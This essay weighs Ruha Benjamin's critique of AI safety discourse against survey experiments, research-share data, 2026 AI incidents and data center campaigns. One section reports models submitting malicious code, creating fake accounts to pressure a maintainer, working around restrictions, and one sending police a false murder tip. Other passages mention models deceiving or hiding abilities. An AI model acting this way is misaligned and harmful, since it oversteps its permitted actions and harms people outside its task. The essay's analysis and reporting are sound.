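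The argument is much stronger on whose lives count. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) quote the physicist Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. When an interviewer asked him about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that "once we're all extinct", the other issues "cease to even matter". That is true, but one could say it about any injustice. Silva and Oduro object that on this reasoning a harm to Black people in particular can never be large enough to count as a catastrophe. A person can reason this way without being a eugenicist, though that distinction may matter little to the people the reasoning leaves out.

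Engineers use "alignment" to mean making an AI system act on human values. According to SSRC's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026), Gebru and Torres hold that aligning AI with the values of Silicon Valley's engineers would itself be the greatest danger. This objection holds even if the theory about ancestry is wrong, because a perfectly obedient system would still obey a particular person or group.

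### Who is in the driver's seat?

For several years, Benjamin has made her argument about technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own momentum and that society can only adapt. The Student Life's *From artificial intelligence to collective wisdom* reported that, in a lecture at Harvey Mudd College, she contrasted stories in which technology saves people with stories in which it slays them, and said that both put technology "in the driver's seat". In Singapore, according to Ong, her examples were *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* on one side and Silicon Valley's utopias on the other. She added that it suits technology moguls for people to believe "that AI has a will of its own" and that nobody can question it.

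This is a fair description of how companies often talk. Executives regularly say that if they don't build a dangerous system, a less careful rival will, which makes their choice sound inevitable. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) independently describes technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

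The charge that AI safety advocates see technology as driving itself is a poor description of those who want to stop AI development. The "If" in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats building it as a choice. They want an international agreement to halt the work, which would make no sense if technology drove itself. Campaigners for a pause take the same view. Like Benjamin, they are telling the public that it can refuse, and her case would be easier to make if she acknowledged this agreement.

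The phrase "a will of its own" also covers two different ideas. One is that AI as a whole will advance no matter what society decides. The other is that a particular system may do things that the people who chose to build and run it did not intend. Benjamin has strong grounds for rejecting the first, but the second is compatible with everything she says about human responsibility.

The health-care algorithm is a good example of the second idea, because it predicted costs when its designers wanted to find sick patients. AI safety researchers worry about the same gap between what people wanted and what they specified in systems that can act for themselves, where it could do more damage before anyone noticed. Benjamin has argued for years that harm does not require malice, which is half of the argument for taking the risk seriously.

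### Does talk of extinction distract people?

In Hesselbein's interview, Benjamin mentioned homelessness and having to pay for health care, then said that "mundane forms of harm can get lost" when all the attention goes to AI, with its hype and doom. This is broader than the usual complaint because, if AI as such is the distraction, research on biased algorithms could also draw attention away from a shortage of housing.

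The usual complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from bias. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second 1,500 there and 1,500 in Britain, and the third 4,800 in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

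Participants then rated AI's capability of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years and how much they would matter. The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The distraction claim predicts that ratings of immediate harms should fall at the same time. They mostly didn't:

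| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12 |
| Capability (1–10) | not measured | not measured | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1–10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, so they adjusted the results for the chance of a fluke. After that, only the increase of 0.18 was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, the only result that favors Benjamin, narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05), and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

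So reading about extinction does not seem to make an ordinary person care less about bias. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes the experiments as support for a general rule that one worry about AI increases another, which goes too far. A person can hold two worries at once, but foundations have limited money and legislatures have limited time. The experiments measured opinions after five headlines. They did not follow several years of grants, laws or newspaper coverage, where Benjamin's claim matters most.

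Silva and Oduro measured the shares of safety and ethics research by using language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of the total. Ethics papers, which include work on bias, stayed between about 5 and 7 percent, and their number rose from 318 to 1,213 because the conferences were growing. Safety research seems to have grown alongside ethics research rather than displacing it, although the ethics share fell to 4.2 percent at the technical conferences. Nobody knows how much ethics research there would have been without the growth in safety research.

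Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were directly about catastrophe, meaning that they dealt mainly with biological weapons, deception by models, keeping models under control, or tests for dangerous abilities. Most of the papers were about understanding how models work internally, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave.

The figures on race are harder to excuse. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro had defined safety narrowly and assigned most research on social bias to ethics, so a low number was likely. But they also found papers in which researchers showed that toxic-language filters, and training to improve models' behavior, had harmed speakers of African American English. Those researchers presented their work as ethics. A safety measure that harms the people it is meant to protect is surely a safety problem.

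Company policy shows a similar gap. Most leading developers have published frameworks listing the dangers that would oblige them to add safeguards or stop, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Silva and Oduro name only two frameworks that cover discrimination, NVIDIA's and Cohere's. Civil rights law still applies to employers and lenders who use AI, so people have some protection. But the gap is better evidence for Benjamin's case than any survey, because it concerns what companies have promised to do.

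Even if the distraction is real, it doesn't follow that people should stop talking about extinction, as an editorial in *Nature* urged them to. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. The principle is sensible, but it doesn't determine how much money a small and uncertain chance deserves, and people could use it to justify almost any budget.

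### What happened in 2026

When Benjamin wrote her essay, it was easier to treat the claim that AGI was "imminent" as salesmanship, but AI has since advanced much faster than most forecasters expected. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of predictions with the results. The public and professional forecasters underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but they were roughly right about the pace of progress even though they had the motives Ruha Benjamin attributes to them.

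Fast progress need not be dangerous, but two reports from October 2026 give more direct evidence about the danger. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In replays, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

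These incidents did little damage and came nowhere near causing extinction. The institute reported no harm from the attack on the software project, and the police system marked the tip as spam. People had also set up the conditions, in the institute's case by giving the model internet access and switching off its safeguards against hacking, so Benjamin could reasonably say that humans were in control throughout. But the models did things that nobody had told them to do, and these affected people outside the companies, so it is no longer reasonable to describe loss of control as only a story. The false tip is also the kind of harm that she studies, because if the police had believed it, they might have gone after an innocent person.

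The same events support her worry about power. The Philadelphia police complained that it had taken two months for anyone to detect and report the false tip. The public depends heavily on the companies for this kind of information, and the companies still set the terms of outside inspection. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, now have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These arrangements are better than no inspection, but they exist because the companies agreed to them.

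### Joining the two concerns

Many people reject the choice between present harms and future ones. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) argues that opinion is much more varied than a split into two camps suggests. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and former White House science adviser, went further. They argued that a technically safe system can still do harm through the institutions that use it, and that no group of experts should decide alone which risks count. The filters that penalized African American English show why engineers need help from people outside their field. Lazar and Nelson's position keeps most of what is right in Benjamin's argument about power, without requiring anyone to think that the technical danger is invented.

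The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025), connects the concerns in another way. In the familiar scenario, a superintelligent system takes over in one decisive event. Kasirzadeh adds a second scenario, in which smaller harms accumulate as AI weakens political and economic institutions, until a shock they could once have survived brings them down. On this account, surveillance, disinformation and unfair automated decisions could be part of an existential risk. This hypothesis is hard to test because societies absorb many injustices without collapsing. Benjamin would also want to ask whether an injustice should have to threaten everyone before it counts.

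## What does Benjamin want done instead?

Benjamin's best-known book is *Race After Technology: Abolitionist Tools for the New Jim Code*. The word "abolitionist" comes from the movements to end slavery and, more recently, prisons. If a court's risk score is unfair to Black defendants, a reformer tries to make it fairer, while an abolitionist first asks whether courts should score people at all and what else might keep the public safe. Asking this first matters because a team that a court hires to improve its score is unlikely to recommend scrapping it.

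There is no point in asking whether a system should exist if nobody can refuse it. Bowdoin's *Ruha Benjamin Reimagines Technology, Shares Ideas for Dismantling Discriminatory Design* describes a 2023 lecture in which she recommended "consentful technology", which applies a standard for sexual consent to personal data: people must give their consent freely, be able to reverse it, know what they are agreeing to, want it, and agree to one specific thing. Few online services would meet this standard. For example, a student who clicks "I agree" on the only homework app her school uses has not chosen freely. The standard works less well for police cameras and hiring algorithms, because a person can't opt out of them alone. People have to refuse those together, through a vote, a law or a protest.

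### Whose ideas get built

*Imagination: A Manifesto* (2024) is about why some futures seem realistic and others don't. Benjamin discussed the book with Hendrix that December, calling imagination a "battlefield" and insisting it can do harm. The Mahindra Humanities Center's summary of her second Tanner Lecture also traces colonialism and eugenics to the human imagination. In her view, a small group has the money and power to build what it imagines, and everyone else has to live with the results.

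The Student Life reported one of her examples, a "lopsided imagination" in which people put millions into the future of medicine but consider health care for all far-fetched. It is a good example because many countries already have universal health care, and providing it requires no new invention.

Instead of stories of doom and paradise, Benjamin offers "ustopia", a word she takes from the novelist Margaret Atwood. She uses it to mean that the future will be what people make of it, good or bad, and it is the working title of her next book. She says people need "abundant imagination", a phrase from the title of the second lecture, to make that future a good one. Punning on AI, she also says the kind worth investing in is "ancestral intelligence". By this she means practical knowledge that experts have dismissed because of who holds it, including what communities learned by surviving the destruction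 of their own worlds. The knee X-ray algorithm, which learned from patients' reports of pain, is some evidence that overlooked knowledge can improve a technical system. But traditions can also be wrong, and Benjamin gives no method for telling which parts to trust.

She also argues that equality would benefit almost everyone, including people who now seem to be winning. Her evidence includes "deaths of despair" from suicide and drugs among White Americans. That is weak support, because the rise that made the phrase famous was among White people without college degrees, who are not the winners in the American economy.

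### Starting with the people affected

Benjamin's example of sham participation is Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google that planned a high-tech district in Toronto and abandoned the project in 2020. She told Hendrix that the company invited Indigenous people to a series of consultations, then issued a report that ignored their recommendations. She called this kind of consultation "democratic theater".

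She contrasted it with Estudio Teddy Cruz + Fonna Forman, a design studio in Southern California that starts from what residents want. Its projects include housing, skate parks and settlements for migrants. Benjamin had only recently learned about the studio, and she did not say how the projects had turned out. She also praised Cooperation Jackson, a network in Mississippi that combines farming, housing, recycling and a workshop for making things. She hopes that what people learn in such places will "trickle up" into planning and policy.

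The Data Workers' Inquiry applies the same idea to the AI industry. In countries such as Kenya and the Philippines, people who label data and screen disturbing material for AI companies research their own working conditions and organize around what they find. Gebru's research institute supports the project. Workers know things about their jobs that an outside auditor might miss, but they need somebody with power over their employers to act on the findings.

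### Culture or guardrails?

On 12 May 2026 Benjamin gave the keynote at a civil rights meeting in Washington hosted by the Center for Civil Rights and Technology. She then held a discussion with Alejandra Montoya-Boyer, the center's vice president, which Hendrix (2026) published in *The Fight for Civil Rights in the Age of AI*. Both want less discrimination and more public control, but disagreed about where to put the effort.

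Montoya-Boyer wants federal law to limit what companies and governments may do with AI. She called for protections for civil rights and workers, and bans on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. She also wants states to remain free to pass their own laws. She described this as a middle ground between dystopia and salvation by technology. As an example of AI helping, she said some automated appraisals of homes in Black neighborhoods are less biased than traditional ones.

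Benjamin called herself a "cultural worker". She thinks people's values and stories create the demand for policies, and pointed out that technology companies are paying six-figure salaries for communications staff while laying off engineers. She praised Detroit's "DiscoTechs", short for "discovering technology", where residents of all ages take computers apart. She sees this as preparation for challenging the city's surveillance program before the council. She said her lab had begun working with Hope Gap XR, a virtual reality project that takes people inside reparations programs in Illinois, New Zealand and Namibia. That remark is better evidence that the lab was still active in 2026 than anything on its website.

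She accepted the need for guardrails, but said that communities should also create their own technologies, which would not "need the same kinds of guardrails" because they have different values built in. One of her examples was the Anti-Eviction Mapping Project, an earlier partner of her students, which helps housing advocates identify landlords who break the law. Another was a satirical app that warns users when they enter a neighborhood at high risk of white-collar crime. Her claim about guardrails is doubtful, because a list of bad landlords can name the wrong person and a community's health records can leak even when the people in charge mean well.

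Benjamin's most ambitious proposal, made late in the discussion, was to put protections in place before companies introduce systems, especially in schools. She said that trying to make individual technologies "a little less harmful, a little more fair" was like playing whack-a-mole, and that nobody releases drugs into the population first and adjusts them afterward. But drug companies wait for approval because a law requires it and an agency enforces that law. A popular movement could help win such a law for AI but could not do the agency's work, so her proposal depends on the kind of federal policy that Montoya-Boyer was defending.

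Benjamin praised the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act in her keynote, according to Montoya-Boyer. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2025) explains that the bill would prohibit AI tools that discriminate, require independent audits and give legal protections to people harmed. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the bill's oversight provisions, according to GovExec's *Democrats bring back AI civil rights bill* (2025). Senator Ed Markey reintroduced it on 2 December 2025, and LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) lists only Democrats as sponsors. In September 2026 it was still in a Senate committee. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

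Benjamin has also had a small formal role in city government. CBS News' *NYC Mayor-elect Zohran Mamdani announces transition committees* lists her among the 18 members of the Committee on Technology, one of 17 committees that advised Mamdani, New York's incoming mayor, in late 2025. More than 400 people served on them. Mamdani said the transition's co-chairs would filter the committees' advice into decisions on hiring and policy, according to Queens Daily Eagle's *Mamdani expands transition, appoints 400 New Yorkers to 17 committees* (2025). There seems to be no public record of what Benjamin recommended or whether the city acted on it.

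### Stopping data centers

In Washington, Benjamin was most hopeful about local campaigns against data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. She said the campaigns unite rural White and urban Black communities, and that people can see a data center, unlike an algorithm. Her objections go beyond water and electricity use. She called the promise of many local jobs "a lie" and said a data center running on clean energy could still serve the police and the military.

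Benjamin told the audience she had read that communities had stopped or delayed two out of every three data centers they challenged. The figure matches Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 Update*, which found that opponents had blocked or delayed 20 of the 30 protested projects it tracked (66 percent). But the update covered only about three months, ending almost a year before she spoke, and its figure counts a delay the same as a cancellation.

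Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports a stricter measure from the research company Heatmap, which found that about 40 percent of data centers facing sustained local opposition are eventually canceled. That is a high rate for neighbors opposing some of the world's richest companies, but most of these projects survive. Most planned projects have no organized opponents, as Heatmap found at least 99 contested projects among 770 planned.

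Since then the campaigns have grown. The later figures come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*, TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) and McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, who used numbers from a different tracker, Relae:

| Period | Projects | Value | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | Blocked or delayed |
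| January–March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped |

The last row can't be compared with the others, but Relae counted only seven stopped projects in the same months of 2025. Local governments stopped 11 of the 16, by denying permission or banning data centers through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five. By spring 2026, 49 states had opposition groups. Benjamin also seems right that the movement is broad, since most of the 2025 cancellations were in Republican states.

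Companies can get around a refusal. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center, but construction began weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported. Some developers are suing to overcome local opposition, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. A company can also build somewhere else. In an essay for Civil Beat (2026), Keolu Fox, a Native Hawaiian genome scientist, and two colleagues described how data centers spread into Malaysia when Singapore ran short of land. A town that blocks a data center may send it to a place with less power to object.

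### Can the alternatives grow?

Fox also supplies Benjamin's favorite alternative to the large data center, the "data terrarium". It is a small, community-owned computer system that uses solar power and discarded graphics chips. *Sovereign AI and Sustainable Computation for Indigenous Communities* (Fox, 2025) proposes using terrariums to store data locally and run small language models for health care, education and the preservation of Indigenous languages. Each would cost less than $10,000. *Indigenous Data Sovereignty, Circular Systems, and Solarpunk Solutions for a Sustainable Future* (Alipio, García-Colón et al., 2024), by Fox's team, suggests asking each tribal nation whether it wants a data center on its land and letting it decide what data to share.

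These are sensible uses, particularly for genetic data that a tribe doesn't want to give to a company. But a terrarium uses only 100 to 500 watts, according to Earth Friendly Computation, the collective that designs them. The 25 data centers canceled in 2025 would have drawn at least 4.7 gigawatts, or an average of about 188 megawatts each. That average equals the power use of about 376,000 of the largest terrariums. Alipio and colleagues say that old chips suit "less intensive computing tasks". Terrariums can make a community less dependent on large companies for some purposes, but they can't replace the systems those companies run.

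The project was also at an early stage. Fox asked for $10,000, including $4,000 for hardware and software, and aimed to have two terrariums working in Indigenous communities within a year. The collective's website describes the design but gives no results from a community that uses one. So far, refusing data centers has spread much faster than building alternatives, which is unsurprising because a campaign can succeed with a petition and a few council votes, while a community computer needs years of funding and maintenance.

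### Who gets to say no?

Benjamin tells designers to involve the people most affected by a problem, but those people often disagree. One resident may worry about her well while another wants the construction work, and a patient in a distant city may benefit from what the computers do. Local control also has an ugly history in the United States, where many suburbs used zoning to keep out apartments and, with them, Black families. Benjamin would presumably answer that the people with the most to lose should decide, rather than whoever has the most influence at a zoning meeting. That principle is fairer, but she does not explain who would identify those people or settle disputes among them.

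The difficulty is worse with very capable AI. A town can refuse a data center, but it can't protect itself from a dangerous system that a company trains elsewhere. Community-owned computers also don't give anyone a way to find out whether a powerful model is hiding what it can do. Refusal would have to cover every company able to build such a system, which would require national laws and probably international agreements.

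Many safety advocates now want exactly that. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The bill puts the question of whether a system should exist before the question of how to make it safe, as abolitionists do. Safety advocates and Benjamin also have the same reason to distrust voluntary promises. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI executives signed a safety accord with President Trump that month, while Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

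The two groups could support the same law for different reasons. Requiring approval before release, as with drugs, would let an agency check a system for both racial bias and dangerous abilities. Campaigns against data centers may already be slowing the most advanced AI a little, whether or not the local opponents worry about human extinction, although companies can build abroad. But an approval agency would also have to know when to approve a system, and for very capable systems that takes the kind of technical safety research that Benjamin's proposals do not include.
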